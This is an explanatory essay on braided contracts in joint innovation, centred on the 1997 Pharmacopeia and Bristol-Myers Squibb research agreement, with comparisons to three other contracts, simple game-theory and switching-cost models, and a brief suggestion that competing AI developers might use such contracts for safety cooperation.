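# Braided contracts and safety cooperation between competing AI developers

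## Why neither courts nor trust alone can govern joint innovation

A braided contract is an agreement in which two organisations make how they work together legally binding and leave the result to trust. Each side must give the other reports and access to its work, review the findings jointly, and follow a fixed procedure for taking disagreements to senior managers, but neither has to deliver an invention. Companies in pharmaceuticals, manufacturing and computing were signing such contracts before anyone had a theory of them. Gilson, Sabel and Scott, three law professors at Columbia University, named the practice. Their *Contracting for Innovation* (2009) described it from a handful of real agreements, and their *Braiding* (2010) set out when it should work and what courts should do about it. Competing AI developers might also use such contracts to cooperate on safety.

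### An invention nobody can describe

Suppose a large drug company understands how a disease works, and a small laboratory has a fast way of searching through millions of chemical compounds. Together they might find a medicine. An ordinary contract would name the product, the price and the delivery date, but neither firm knows yet which compound it will be, what it will cost to make, or whether a suitable one exists. If they set a target anyway, such as a compound of a certain strength within two years, the research may well show that they chose the wrong one, and one firm would then have a legal right to something that neither should want.

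The same problem arises outside drug research. Different suppliers designed the wing and the fuselage of the Boeing 787, and a new idea for the wing was worth nothing unless the fuselage changed to match. Gilson and colleagues call this a coordination cascade, in which one firm's improvement forces its partner to adjust, which forces the first firm to adjust in turn. They also draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the odds and can insure against a bad outcome, from uncertainty, where there are no odds to know. Firms that invent together continually face uncertainty, because each answer raises new questions.

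In principle, a contract could still work if it listed every possible event and what each party must do in response. Nobody writes such contracts, and Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, list the reasons economists usually give: the events are hard to foresee, costly to write down in full, and costly to have a court enforce. Every real contract therefore has gaps, and it matters who fills them.

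### What a court can check

One way to govern joint innovation is formal enforcement, which means enforcement by a court or by an arbitrator whose rulings the state will make the loser pay. Courts can force people to hand over information, which business partners can't do. Courts need this power because a judge doesn't see the events in dispute and has to reconstruct them afterward from what the two opposing sides provide.

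Lawyers and economists distinguish between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties can see it for themselves, whether or not they could prove it to an outsider. It is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or arbitrator at acceptable cost. For example, a scientist from the drug company who visits the laboratory every month will soon observe that the laboratory has put its weakest chemists on the project, but proving this to a judge would take staff records, expert witnesses and a long argument about what makes a chemist weak. Whether the laboratory sent its quarterly report by 1 April is verifiable, since anyone can look at the email. With enough money and witnesses, a party could prove many other facts, but the expense would make the contract not worth having.

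Parties can make a judge's job easier or harder by how they draft. A rule states exactly what must happen, such as that the buyer pays on delivery of a widget of a specified weight. To apply it, the judge needs a set of scales. A standard is looser, and might say that the buyer pays on delivery of a widget in excellent condition. The judge then has to decide whether weight affects excellence, and how much. To do that, the judge needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the parties cared about. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) treats the choice between rules and standards as a choice about who picks the proxy. The parties pick it themselves when they draft precise terms, and leave it to the court when they use vague terms such as "best efforts".

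Parties can have good reason to use vague terms, because a court that picks the proxy later knows how events turned out, which the parties could not know when they signed. In a relatively stable trade, a sensible mix of rules and standards can work fairly well.

Courts and trust both work less well under high uncertainty. Gilson and colleagues use the example of a seller who promises to build a customised machine to an exact specification at a fixed price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is $8 million and the machine is worth $9 million to the buyer, but costs rise until building it would take $12 million. Building it would now waste $3 million, so the parties should cancel. But the buyer has a right to the machine, and the seller would lose $4 million by building it. The buyer can therefore demand nearly $4 million to cancel, although the deal was only ever worth $1 million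 to it. Economists call this a hold-up. Had events gone the other way, the seller might have been able to hold up the buyer. The main damage comes earlier, because firms that foresee a hold-up invest less in the project from the start.

If the parties instead agree to adjust the specification "in good faith" when costs change, the seller has every reason to choose the cheapest machine it can pass off as a good-faith adjustment, and a judge who does not build machines may allow it. Joint research is even harder to judge, because it is hard to think of a proxy that tracks good work even roughly. A team that spends a year on a dead end looks diligent if the judge counts hours worked, and a team that stops early for good scientific reasons looks lazy if the judge counts compounds tested.

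The uncertainty about the machine eventually ends, and the parties can then bargain knowing the facts. Much contract theory depends on this later bargain. Its usual solution is for the parties to decide in advance who will have the stronger position in it, usually the one whose investment matters most. In a joint invention, however, the uncertainty may last for years, and nobody can tell at the start whose investment will matter most next quarter.

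### What partners can see for themselves

If courts cannot enforce an agreement, the partners might enforce it themselves, for example by ending the relationship, damaging a partner's reputation or responding in kind. Gilson and colleagues divide this informal enforcement into three kinds.

- Lost business. A firm that cheats loses future dealings with its partner, and with others too if word gets around.
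- Personal disposition. Some people keep promises, reward fairness and punish cheating even when they gain nothing by it. Across many experiments the share of subjects who behave this way runs from about 40 to 60 per cent, and a similar share behave selfishly.
- Group pressure. In a small, close-knit trading community, the members can shut out a cheat from business and social life together.

When it works, informal enforcement is cheaper than going to court, because the only expense is monitoring the partner. It can also rest on facts that no judge could establish, like the quality of those chemists. Different kinds of informal enforcement also support each other. In one experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues, shirking fell from 65 to 21 per cent once the experimenters added a stage in which players could respond to what the others had done.

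These laboratory experiments are good evidence that many people reciprocate, but much weaker evidence about how often two companies will. A company acts through its employees, and an employee may cheat a partner to earn a year-end bonus even if the company suffers for it later. Gilson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

Informal enforcement also depends on reading the partner correctly, a weakness that better people would not fix. When one team says "good idea, but what about side effects?", it may be helping or stalling, and in unfamiliar work the other team often cannot tell which.

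Game theorists study this with a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other side did last. It does very well when players see each other's actions clearly, but mistakes, which theorists call noise, can lead one side to punish a partner who meant no harm. If the laboratory holds back some data for a week to check them, the drug company may take this for cheating and withhold its own data in return. The laboratory then retaliates against what is now a real defection, and the two go on punishing each other until another mistake happens to break the cycle.

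A little arithmetic shows how bad this gets. Let *e* be the chance that a firm misreads its partner's last move, and let *g* be the share of apparent defections that it forgives. Over a long run, each firm cooperates at a rate *c* that satisfies

*c* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, where *s* = *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*.

Here *s* is the chance that a firm believes its partner has just cooperated. Without forgiveness (*g* = 0), the solution is *c* = 50 per cent for any *e* above zero, and making mistakes rarer only delays the fall to that level. Forgiveness helps a lot if mistakes are rare. When firms misread one move in a hundred and forgive one apparent defection in ten, cooperation recovers to 92 per cent. When they misread one move in five, the same forgiveness raises it only to 61 per cent. Forgiving a third of apparent defections would raise that to 78 per cent, but a partner who really is cheating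 would then go unpunished for a third of its defections.

Generosity is well known to beat strict retaliation in a mildly noisy game. But a party can tolerate being generous only if it has some reason to believe in its partner's good faith, such as a long history together or the partner's known character. Two strangers attempting something new have neither. Gilson and colleagues conclude that in this setting the parties stop forgiving each other, and retaliation escalates until the relationship ends. They argue this from the logic of repeated games rather than from data on failed partnerships, but the logic seems sound. Informal enforcement works best when the same people repeatedly do the same thing together, and joint invention with a new partner is nearly the opposite.

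### The puzzle and the proposal

Economists' standard answer for firms in this position was to merge. Oliver Williamson and others argued that when two firms must each invest in assets that are useful only to the other, fear of hold-ups will lead them to combine. General Motors' acquisitions of its suppliers in the 1920s were the textbook example. Rapid technical change should have strengthened the incentive to merge. Yet over the two decades before 2009, many companies relied more on outside firms. American car makers sold off component businesses, IBM began buying parts that it had long insisted on making, and drug companies took research projects to small start-ups. Gilson and colleagues attribute this shift to the fact that no single company could keep up with the latest advances in every field its products depended on.

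That explains why firms wanted outside partners, but not how they could risk relying on them. One school pointed to standard interfaces, which let each firm make its own piece of the product without knowing much about the others. But fixed interfaces also freeze the design. A study of hard disk drives found that engineers could fully predict a drive's performance from its components only at the low end of the market. Another school pointed to long relationships and social ties. Those exist, but firms that relied on them alone would have little reason to write the long, elaborate contracts that these firms were writing.

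Gilson, Sabel and Scott proposed braided contracts, in which enforceable duties to share information and review it jointly support an informal agreement about the result. The enforceable terms cover things a court can verify, such as what information the parties will share, when they will review it together and who will settle a disagreement. The result itself is left to informal enforcement. They argue that the required exchange of information lets each side see what the other is doing, which informal enforcement had lacked. Trust then grows out of the contract, whereas earlier theorists had treated it as something the parties either brought with them or lacked. Each side also learns things about its partner that it would have to learn again about a replacement, which gives both sides a reason not to walk out or provoke the other to do so.

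The evidence for the proposal was thin at first. The 2009 article started from twelve contracts and closely examined three, which it presented as illustrations of the theory rather than proof. The 2010 article added a model case, a 1997 research agreement between the small drug-discovery firm Pharmacopeia and the much larger Bristol-Myers Squibb.

### How much the law should punish

A braided contract still needs the backing of a court, and it matters what the court is willing to punish. High-powered enforcement applies ordinary contract remedies when a party fails to deliver a promised result or action. Low-powered enforcement punishes only provable cheating on the promise to collaborate, not low effort or poor results. Under low-powered enforcement, a court could penalize the laboratory for secretly passing the drug company's data to a competitor, but if the laboratory works half-heartedly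 and finds nothing, the drug company's only remedy is to leave.

Gilson and colleagues want courts to use only low-powered enforcement during the collaborative phase, mainly because they think heavier sanctions would weaken the trust that the contract is meant to build. The term is slightly misleading because it refers to the kind of duty a court enforces, not the size of the penalty. A court that strips a firm of valuable rights for stealing its partner's secrets is still using low-powered enforcement.

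A court could award reliance damages, which compensate the injured party for what it spent because it trusted the promise, or expectation damages, which compensate it for what it would have gained had the other side kept the promise. Suppose the laboratory spent $3 million on the joint search before the drug company broke the agreement, and a successful drug would have earned the laboratory $200 million. Reliance damages would be $3 million, while expectation damages could approach $200 million even though nobody has found the drug. To award expectation damages, a court would have to assume that the search would have succeeded, that the two firms would then have agreed on terms and that the product would have sold. Gilson and colleagues regard that as speculation and favour reliance damages.

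A $3 million judgment would do little to deter a firm that could make $50 million by misusing its partner's data. For the theory to hold, the partners must start small, so that there is little worth stealing early on, and each must have too much to lose from ending the relationship by the time there is more to steal. That is plausible for a drug search that proceeds in stages, but less so when the first thing a partner hands over is already valuable.

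Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem if they want to cooperate on safety. Two of them can promise to share the results of a specific test by a set date, and an arbitrator could check from the files whether they did. But neither can do much to prove that a model is safe, so a contract that promised safe models would be hard to enforce, just like one that promised a new drug.

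## The enforceable duties to share, review and escalate

Gilson, Sabel and Scott later used Pharmacopeia's *Collaboration and License Agreement* (1997) with Bristol-Myers Squibb as their model. In its 43 pages, the two firms agreed, among other things, on what each would show the other, how they would decide what to do next, and who could sell anything they found. Both disclaimed any guarantee of success and agreed that failing to find a useful compound would not be a breach.

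Pharmacopeia made "libraries", large collections of chemical compounds coded so that chemists could identify which compound had produced an effect. Bristol-Myers wanted compounds that acted on certain targets, which are molecules in the body involved in a disease. The public copy of the contract omits the targets and the sums of money. According to The Pharma Letter's *BM-S & Pharmacopeia In $40 Million Alliance* (1997), the project was a three-year search involving two receptors with a role in diseases such as asthma, and was potentially worth about $40 million before royalties.

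### What each firm must show the other

The firms work from a written annual research plan, which sets the year's objectives and each firm's tasks. The objectives have to match what Bristol-Myers is paying. Talks on the next plan start at least three months before the year ends, and both firms sign the result. A task such as screening a named library against a named target can be checked, unlike a promise to "look for a compound". Each firm can therefore see whether its partner has dropped a task, and so could an arbitrator.

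Signing the first plan also starts the three-year term, and Bristol-Myers's first payments are due within ten days. The two firms therefore have to agree on a year's work before any money is paid, which tests whether they can agree early on, when little is at stake.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each firm sends a written summary of its work to the steering committee, the joint body that directs the research. Pharmacopeia must include its data on the relevant compounds and any laboratory tests it has developed for them. Every six months, each firm also sends a more detailed report directly to the other. It is much harder to check whether a report is complete than whether it arrived on time, because a firm with something to hide could leave it out of a summary that looks complete.

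For that reason, the firms also gave each other ways to check the reports. Each must keep proper laboratory records and give the other reasonable access to its data on every compound in the project. A Bristol-Myers scientist who doubts a summary can ask for the underlying results. If the firms later go to arbitration, the same records serve as evidence.

Each firm must also let the other's people visit the laboratory, at agreed times and with reasonable notice, and talk informally with the scientists there or by telephone. A visitor learns things that no report contains, such as who is really working on the project and whether they seem competent. Most of this is observable, but very little is verifiable. An arbitrator could easily establish that Pharmacopeia had refused a visit, but not that the visitor came away with a bad impression. So formal enforcement protects the visit, and informal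 enforcement covers the response to what the visitor learns. If the visitor comes home worried, Bristol-Myers can ask harder questions or decline to extend the project.

Each firm owns what its own staff invent, except that the two jointly own any patent on a compound that works against the targets. A firm that found such a compound might therefore want to hide it until the collaboration ended, so a separate rule in the contract requires each firm to report any invention to the other promptly. An arbitrator could compare the report with the laboratory records to see whether the firm had delayed disclosure.

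The contract gives Bristol-Myers less access than Gilson and colleagues suggest when they describe an open laboratory with open inspection of all data. Pharmacopeia can withhold its own high-speed screening technology, the coding methods it licenses from Columbia University and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and data on compounds it has already licensed to someone else. Bristol-Myers can see the results but has no right to learn how the technology produces them. This makes sense because Pharmacopeia sold the use of that technology to other drug companies, and a partner that learned how to build it would no longer need Pharmacopeia.

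Other clauses limit what a firm can do with what it learns about the other. During the agreement and for five years afterward, neither firm may pass on the other's confidential information or use it for purposes the contract does not allow. Each can review the other's scientific papers about the project at least 90 days before submission. Neither may try to hire away the other's staff during the research or for a year after it. This is a sensible precaution, because each firm's scientists visit the other's laboratory and can learn who its best people are.

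The contract leaves the substance of the work to trust, so it seems out of place that one clause requires each firm to use "all reasonable efforts" and staff with enough skill and experience. Judges find such vague standards hard to apply to research. Gilson and colleagues think that firms include these terms to tell each other what they expect, with no real intention of suing over them. They may well be right, but an arbitrator could still find that a firm had broken the clause, and the contract puts no cap on damages. Gilson and colleagues want courts to use low-powered enforcement for contracts like this one, but Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers did not write that into theirs.

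### Why one sceptic can hold things up

The steering committee has three members from each firm and meets at least once a quarter. It approves and amends the annual plan, monitors progress and sets the criteria for choosing which compounds to pursue. It keeps minutes and a written record of every decision. Members learn how their counterparts think by attending the meetings. The minutes mainly help people who weren't there, such as a vice president who has to settle a dispute a year later.

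All decisions must be unanimous. Each firm has three seats, so even under majority voting either firm could block the other if its members voted together. Unanimity also lets a single member block a decision that everyone else supports, including colleagues from the same firm. That power is probably weaker than it sounds, because each firm can replace its members at any time by written notice.

Suppose Pharmacopeia's chemists want to spend six months on a family of compounds that looks strong in the test tube, but a toxicologist from Bristol-Myers suspects that it will damage the liver. If one firm could decide alone, an enthusiastic manager there could overrule her. Under unanimity, the chemists need her agreement, and she can withhold it until she sees data, without having to prove that the compounds are dangerous. The quickest way to get her agreement is to ask what test would change her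 mind and run it.

The chemists can also use the test to judge whether the toxicologist's objection is sincere. If the result is clean and she drops her objection, they know she meant it. If she keeps asking for more tests, they have reason to think she is stalling.

A firm with a veto could refuse to agree to anything until its partner gave it better terms, which is known as a hold-up. Gilson and colleagues admit that unanimity usually makes hold-ups worse. They reply that a firm can show good faith by not abusing its veto, and that unanimity is common in these contracts but not essential. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle what happens when a firm does abuse its veto.

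### Passing disagreements up

If the committee can't agree, the matter goes to the two senior vice presidents in charge of drug discovery, who must meet promptly and try in good faith to settle it. If they fail, it goes to Pharmacopeia's chief executive and the president of Bristol-Myers's research institute. Gilson and colleagues describe this last pair as the two chief executives, but Bristol-Myers's chief executive has no part in the procedure. Gilson and colleagues call this combination of unanimous joint decisions and escalation of unresolved disagreements to senior managers the "contract referee mechanism".

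The mechanism discourages obstinacy because managers dislike having to settle their staff's arguments. Gilson and colleagues write, "The subordinates' job is to resolve problems, not escalate them." If the toxicologist still refuses after a clean test, her vice president will hear the other side and have to defend her position to Pharmacopeia's vice president, who will have the test result. She can foresee that meeting, and so can the chemists if they are the ones being unreasonable. Most disputes should therefore end before the vice presidents meet.

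Senior managers can also stop a misunderstanding from turning into a feud, because they took no part in the original argument and can ask both teams what happened. If Pharmacopeia holds back some results to check them and Bristol-Myers's scientists become suspicious, they can complain to a vice president instead of retaliating. The vice president can then call Pharmacopeia and learn about the checking. Even when the suspicion is correct, a complaint does less damage than retaliation.

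A referee who made misreadings rarer could be very useful, because a little forgiveness is much more effective when mistakes are rare. No real vice president will catch every misreading, but even a modest improvement would help.

This argument assumes that managers are impatient with their own staff and open to the other side's evidence. Some managers are loyal instead and will back their people whatever the data show. And if a firm's staff are stalling on their leaders' orders, escalating the dispute only brings it to the people who caused it. Even when managers behave as the theory expects, some good objections will be dropped in committee, because a scientist with a sound worry that she can't yet prove will be just as reluctant to bother her boss as one who is merely stubborn.

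The evidence for the mechanism is fairly thin. Gilson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who observed in the 1960s that salespeople who had to face angry customers put pressure on the production staff responsible. The analogy is reasonable, but they have no record of how often the Pharmacopeia committee disagreed, how many disputes reached senior managers, or how those managers settled them.

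### What happens if nobody can agree

If the two most senior managers also fail to agree, Bristol-Myers may end the research. A separate clause lets it quit at any time, without giving a reason, on 90 days' notice, contrary to Gilson and colleagues' suggestion that it can stop funding a project it has lost faith in only after such a deadlock. Pharmacopeia can leave only if Bristol-Myers breaches the contract or becomes insolvent.

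The procedure still matters because the two ways of leaving have different consequences. Suppose Bristol-Myers leaves during the first three years. If it leaves after a deadlock, it must keep funding the research for two quarters after the one in which it gives notice. In return, it keeps its licences, and Pharmacopeia must send it a final report detailed enough for it to continue the research. If it leaves without a deadlock, it must make a termination payment, it loses its licences, and Pharmacopeia may work on the same targets with another company.

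So Bristol-Myers can always leave, but it gives up the project's results if it does so without first arguing its case. This seems better than the outright ban that Gilson and colleagues describe, because a company that wants to stop and can't is unlikely to do good research. But Bristol-Myers could have its committee members and then its senior managers refuse everything, and still leave with its licences intact. Pharmacopeia could object that this was bad faith, but it would struggle to prove it. Pharmacopeia's main protection is the extra funding.

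A dispute about the contract goes first to mediation, where a neutral outsider helps the two firms look for a settlement but cannot impose one. If mediation fails, three arbitrators must reach a final decision within a year. They must be independent experts with a suitable background, and they can limit how much evidence each side may demand from the other.

The contract sends "any dispute" to arbitration, which could include a disagreement about chemistry. But the contract contains no test for which compound is more promising, so the arbitrators would have no standard for deciding such a disagreement. They could much more easily decide whether a firm withheld a report, refused an inspection or leaked its partner's data, using the signed plan, the reports, the minutes and the laboratory records. The process duties require the firms to produce all of these documents, which helps the partners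 monitor each other and makes a later case easier to prove.

### Dividing the gains in advance

If the research succeeds, the two firms go from working together to competing for the money, so the contract sets out who gets what before the research begins. Bristol-Myers gets an exclusive worldwide licence to develop and sell any compound that works against the targets. It pays Pharmacopeia a sum at each milestone, such as the start of human trials or the approval of a drug, and then a royalty on sales, whether or not anyone holds a patent.

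Bristol-Myers must put as much effort into these compounds as it would into comparable ones of its own. If it doesn't, or if it stops developing everything aimed at a particular target, Pharmacopeia can cancel the licences for those compounds after the research ends and take them elsewhere. The two firms must then negotiate in good faith over any Bristol-Myers technology that Pharmacopeia would need. The rule is stricter for compounds that turn out to work against something other than the original targets. Bristol-Myers loses its licence to these unless it reaches each stage of development within a set number of years or pays to keep the licence.

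Gilson and colleagues call such arrangements nested options. An option is a right that its holder may use or ignore. Bristol-Myers has the first option, to develop the compound, and Pharmacopeia's option takes effect if Bristol-Myers lets its own lapse.

To see why the firms agreed at the start on who would get the money, suppose they hadn't. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a successful compound would be worth $100 million and that the project has a 20 per cent chance of finding one if Pharmacopeia shares everything it learns. The firms would then have to bargain over the money once they had a compound.

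If Pharmacopeia has shared everything, Bristol-Myers could finish the drug alone and still make $80 million. The firms then bargain only over the other $20 million, and an even split gives Pharmacopeia $10 million. But if Pharmacopeia has withheld a crucial step in making the compound, Bristol-Myers can't finish the drug alone, and an even split of the full $100 million gives Pharmacopeia $50 million.

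Secrecy also slows the research. If it halves the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected value of the whole project falls from $20 million to $10 million. Pharmacopeia would still hide the step, because it would make $5 million on average by hiding it and only $2 million by sharing it. Bristol-Myers has the same temptation to hide its own data. The closer the two companies come to a discovery, the more they can gain from hiding, so Gilson and colleagues conclude that success would become "self-limiting".

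Now suppose the firms agree at the start on payments to Pharmacopeia worth 10 per cent of the compound's value. Pharmacopeia can expect $2 million if it shares and $1 million if it hides, so it shares. The $2 million is no more than it would have got by being open and bargaining later, but the agreement works because hiding no longer increases its share. Pharmacopeia could still keep the crucial step secret and demand a higher royalty, but that would break its duty to disclose discoveries, and Bristol-Myers already has a licence to the know-how it needs to make the compound.

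Once a compound looks good, the larger firm could also threaten to drop the project unless the smaller firm accepts a lower royalty. It would know that a big company can withstand a delay much better than a small one. The smaller firm's right to take the compound elsewhere protects it against this threat, and that protection should get stronger as the compound passes each trial and other drug companies can see that it works. The protection is weaker early on, because another company might reasonably wonder what is wrong with a compound that its first developer has abandoned. Gilson and colleagues have to assume that the compound's promise is visible enough to overcome that suspicion.

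### Why the money stays out of the laboratory

The terms on licences and royalties are high-powered, meaning that a firm that fails to pay what it owes faces the ordinary remedies for breach. That is reasonable because a court can check most of what matters by this stage. Royalties, for example, depend on invoices. Bristol-Myers must keep its sales records for three years and open them once a year to an outside accountant, and it pays for the inspection if the accountant finds it has underpaid by more than 5 per cent.

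The same approach would do harm during the research. If penalties depended on results, a chemist who reported in month five that a family of compounds had failed would give the other firm evidence for a claim, so she would be tempted to call the failure a delay. Under these contracts, failure is not a breach, so she can report it plainly, and her partners need that news to decide what to try next. Gilson and colleagues therefore want a clear line between the search for a product and its sale, so that the strong incentives used for sales don't drive out cooperation in the research.

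The line is less clear in the contract than in the theory. The amount Bristol-Myers pays for an optimised compound depends on how many months the search took. It also pays for research at a higher rate once there is a promising compound for each target. The steering committee sets the criteria for such compounds and decides when the higher rate begins, so its scientific judgments affect how much Bristol-Myers pays. This gives Pharmacopeia's scientists a reason to call a compound promising and Bristol-Myers's scientists a reason to ask for another test.

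These payments seem to have worked at least once. According to BioCentury's *Pharmacopeia, Bristol-Myers deal* (2001), Pharmacopeia received a milestone payment for finding an anti-inflammatory compound that met criteria for potency, efficacy and oral absorption. The partner, the disease and the type of payment all fit the 1997 contract, so the payment probably came from that project or an extension of it. This is a good sign for the contract, but firms with conventional research agreements also sometimes find a compound and pay for it.

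Gilson and colleagues apply the same backward reasoning to failure. The head of the funding company will want the right to pull out of a hopeless project, but will also want to avoid pulling out by mistake. Good reports and a step-by-step review reduce that risk. They also reassure the smaller firm that its partner won't leave on a whim, which gives it less reason to protect itself by hiding things. On this account, two sensible executives who thought ahead would arrive at something like the Pharmacopeia contract. Gilson and colleagues call this "a just-so story" and suspect that such contracts developed bit by bit, as lawyers kept what worked. The reasoning may still be sound, but nobody has shown that the parties followed it.

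### How three other contracts compare

Gilson and colleagues call the Pharmacopeia contract prototypical but not representative. They compare it to a robin, which is a more typical bird than a penguin regardless of how many penguins there are. They chose the contract because it has all the features that define the category, and it doesn't show how common those features are.

The three contracts in the 2009 article show how much the features can vary. All three came from public collections drawn mostly from company filings with the American securities regulator, which requires listed companies to disclose their important contracts. The collections therefore probably leave out small private deals.

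The contract closest to the prototype is Ligand Pharmaceuticals' *Research, Development and License Agreement* (1999) with the drug company Warner-Lambert, for drugs that act on oestrogen receptors. It requires monthly reports and sets up a joint committee of three members from each firm, which must decide unanimously, with escalation to two senior executives. Warner-Lambert can abandon the project after 15 months or continue for another three years, and if it later drops a compound, Ligand can usually develop it instead. The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that the deal could bring Ligand $13 million in research funding, plus milestone payments and royalties. She also reported that the firms had not yet decided which diseases to work on, so they signed the contract without knowing what they would make.

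Apple's 1996 contract with the manufacturer SCI combines joint design with an ordinary purchase agreement. Apple sold SCI a factory in Colorado and promised to buy a share of its computers and circuit boards from SCI for three years. For the boards, the share was 60 per cent in the first year, 50 in the second and 40 in the third. Neither company could describe the later products in advance, so they agreed to plan them together. SCI gives Apple progress reports, production cost figures and access to its facilities, and Apple shares its sales forecasts. Each company names one manager to run the agreement, and disputes those two can't settle go to more senior managers. But Apple alone decides whether to accept design changes once production has begun. Neither side has any further obligation after three years, and Gilson and colleagues argue that switching costs, the trouble and expense of finding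 and teaching a new partner, keep the relationship going.

The 2001 contract between Deere, which makes farm machinery, and Stanadyne, which makes fuel-injection parts, is atypical of the group. It runs for five years but doesn't oblige Deere to buy any parts, or Stanadyne to make any, until Deere places an order. The more important arrangement is a separate Deere programme called Achieving Excellence. Twice a year, teams from across Deere grade each supplier on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", which covers things like attitude and communication. Suppliers can rise from "Conditional" to "Partner", and those that stay Partners for five straight years enter a hall of fame.

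| | Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers | Warner-Lambert and Ligand | Apple and SCI | Deere and Stanadyne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Quarterly and half-yearly reports, visits, access to data | Monthly reports, inspection of records | Progress reports, inspections, shared costs and forecasts | Deere grades Stanadyne twice a year |
| Joint decisions | Unanimous committee of six | Unanimous committee of six | Joint product plans; Apple controls later changes | No joint committee |
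| Escalation | Two levels of senior managers, then mediation and arbitration | Two senior executives, then legal remedies | From one manager at each firm up the two hierarchies | More senior executives, then arbitration |
| Gains divided in advance | Licence, milestones, royalties, return of rights | Licence, milestones, royalties, return of rights | Purchase shares and a pricing formula for three years | Prices and shared cost savings on actual orders |

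The differences partly follow from how long each pair of firms expected to work together. A drug search ends with a compound that one firm will sell, so the partners need to settle in advance what happens then. Deere and Stanadyne foresaw no such end, since they had already completed one five-year contract and could expect Deere to keep needing new parts.

The Deere contract is a poor example of a braided contract. Stanadyne promises to "strive" to meet the standards of the Achieving Excellence programme, but Gilson and colleagues point out that the contract sets no consequence if it doesn't, so the promise isn't enforceable. The programme is also mostly one-way, with Deere inspecting Stanadyne. If firms can learn enough about each other through an arrangement like this, enforceable process duties may matter less than the theory claims, at least between partners with a long history. The two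 drug contracts are much better examples, but both pair a large company with a small laboratory that lacks the means to bring a drug to market by itself. Surveys of alliance agreements would be needed to show whether firms in other positions write similar contracts.

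## How shared knowledge makes a partner costly to replace

Gilson and colleagues argue that reports, visits and joint meetings raise each firm's switching costs, which include the work of bringing a new partner to the same level of shared knowledge. In their view, these higher switching costs discourage a firm from cheating its partner, which the reports, visits and meetings can't prevent by themselves.

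If Apple had wanted to replace its manufacturer SCI after two years, a new manufacturer would have had to learn a production process that Apple and SCI had designed around SCI's strengths. Apple would not have known what the new manufacturer could do or how it behaved in a dispute, and it could have learned the latter only by going through a few disputes with it. Losing months to this learning does even more harm in an industry where everyone is racing.

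Switching costs are usually seen as bad. A software company that makes its files hard to export, for example, traps its customers for its own benefit. In a braided contract, both firms create the switching costs together, and these costs grow only as fast as the firms learn. Gilson and colleagues think firms choose this deliberately.

### Trust as a product of the contract

Gilson and colleagues expect a braided contract to produce a narrow kind of trust. They expect each partner to become confident that the other won't exploit the weaknesses that come with depending on each other, and increasingly confident that the other can do the work.

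Much of this is closer to prudence than to trust in the everyday sense. Most people would call it prudence, for example, if Apple stayed loyal to SCI only because replacing it would be very expensive. Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that they could have based the whole argument on self-interest. They chose not to because experiments convinced them that some people like to return favours, and a sensible firm will want to know whether it is dealing with such people.

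A joint project lets a firm find this out early, when there is little to steal. A scientist who volunteers an awkward result in the first months, or drops an objection after a clean test, reveals something about herself at low risk to everyone. Gilson and colleagues argue that an opportunist who behaved well while waiting for the stakes to rise would have to keep up the act for a long time, 15 months in the Warner-Lambert contract and three years in Apple's. They add that an honest firm recovers some of that effort through a better reputation, and that a cheat can't easily repeat the trick once someone has exposed it.

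The second part of the reply is weak, because the same article argues that reputation works poorly in these markets. Most drug projects fail through bad luck, so an outsider who hears that one failed learns little about who was to blame.

The best evidence cited on gradual trust comes from ordinary trade. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff studied firms in countries with poor legal systems, where suppliers often let customers pay later. After two years, the share of a sale that suppliers gave on credit was on average 14 percentage points higher than at the start. This fits the theory, but relationships that last two years are also the ones that began with better partners, and it is much easier to observe whether a customer has paid an invoice than whether a developer is doing honest research.

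### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. The numbers are invented, in millions of dollars, and only illustrate the logic.

Two firms work together in rounds. In any round, a firm could cheat, perhaps by selling its partner's data, and gain *D* = 10. If the partner notices, it leaves. The cheat then loses *F* = 4 in dealings it would otherwise have had, and also has to pay its switching cost *S* to replace the partner. *S* starts at zero and grows by 2 each round, so it equals 2*n* in round *n*, counting from round 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

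*D* ≤ *F* + *S*, which here means 10 ≤ 4 + 2*n*.

This holds from round 3 onward. Before that, a firm that cared only about money would cheat unless a court could make it pay the difference, which is 6 in round 0, 4 in round 1 and 2 in round 2. Almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with enforcement by the parties themselves, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021).

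So far the partner always notices. If it notices only with probability *p*, the cheat's expected loss shrinks, and cooperation holds by itself only if

*D* ≤ *p*(*F* + *S*).

At *p* = 0.5, that first happens in round 8. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 1 therefore makes the partnership safe five rounds sooner. It also reduces the legal sanction the firms need in the meantime, because it takes a larger penalty to deter a firm that expects to get away with cheating half the time.

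| Round | Cost of losing the partner (*F* + *S*) | Sanction needed if the partner always notices | Sanction needed if it notices half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The process duties therefore help in two ways, because reports and visits raise *p* and the learning raises *S*. But the sanctions in the table depend on a partner being able to prove whatever it notices, and often it can't. They also have to be largest at the start, when a firm suing for reliance damages can recover almost nothing because it has spent almost nothing.

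The firms can avoid this problem by starting small. If a firm can steal only 4 in the first round, and that amount grows by 2 each round, then *D* never exceeds *F* + *S*, and the firms don't need a court as long as the partner always notices theft. If the partner notices half the time, the amount has to start at 2 and grow by 1. Deere went further with Stanadyne by not committing to buy anything until it placed an order.

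General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies in the 1920s, are an older example of partners who managed without a court. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg showed that no court would have enforced their supply contract, which economists had long treated as a lesson in hold-ups. Gilson and colleagues read the contract as a way for the two firms to learn about each other. It is not a very comforting precedent, because General Motors ended up buying Fisher Body.

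### Why early failures do the most damage

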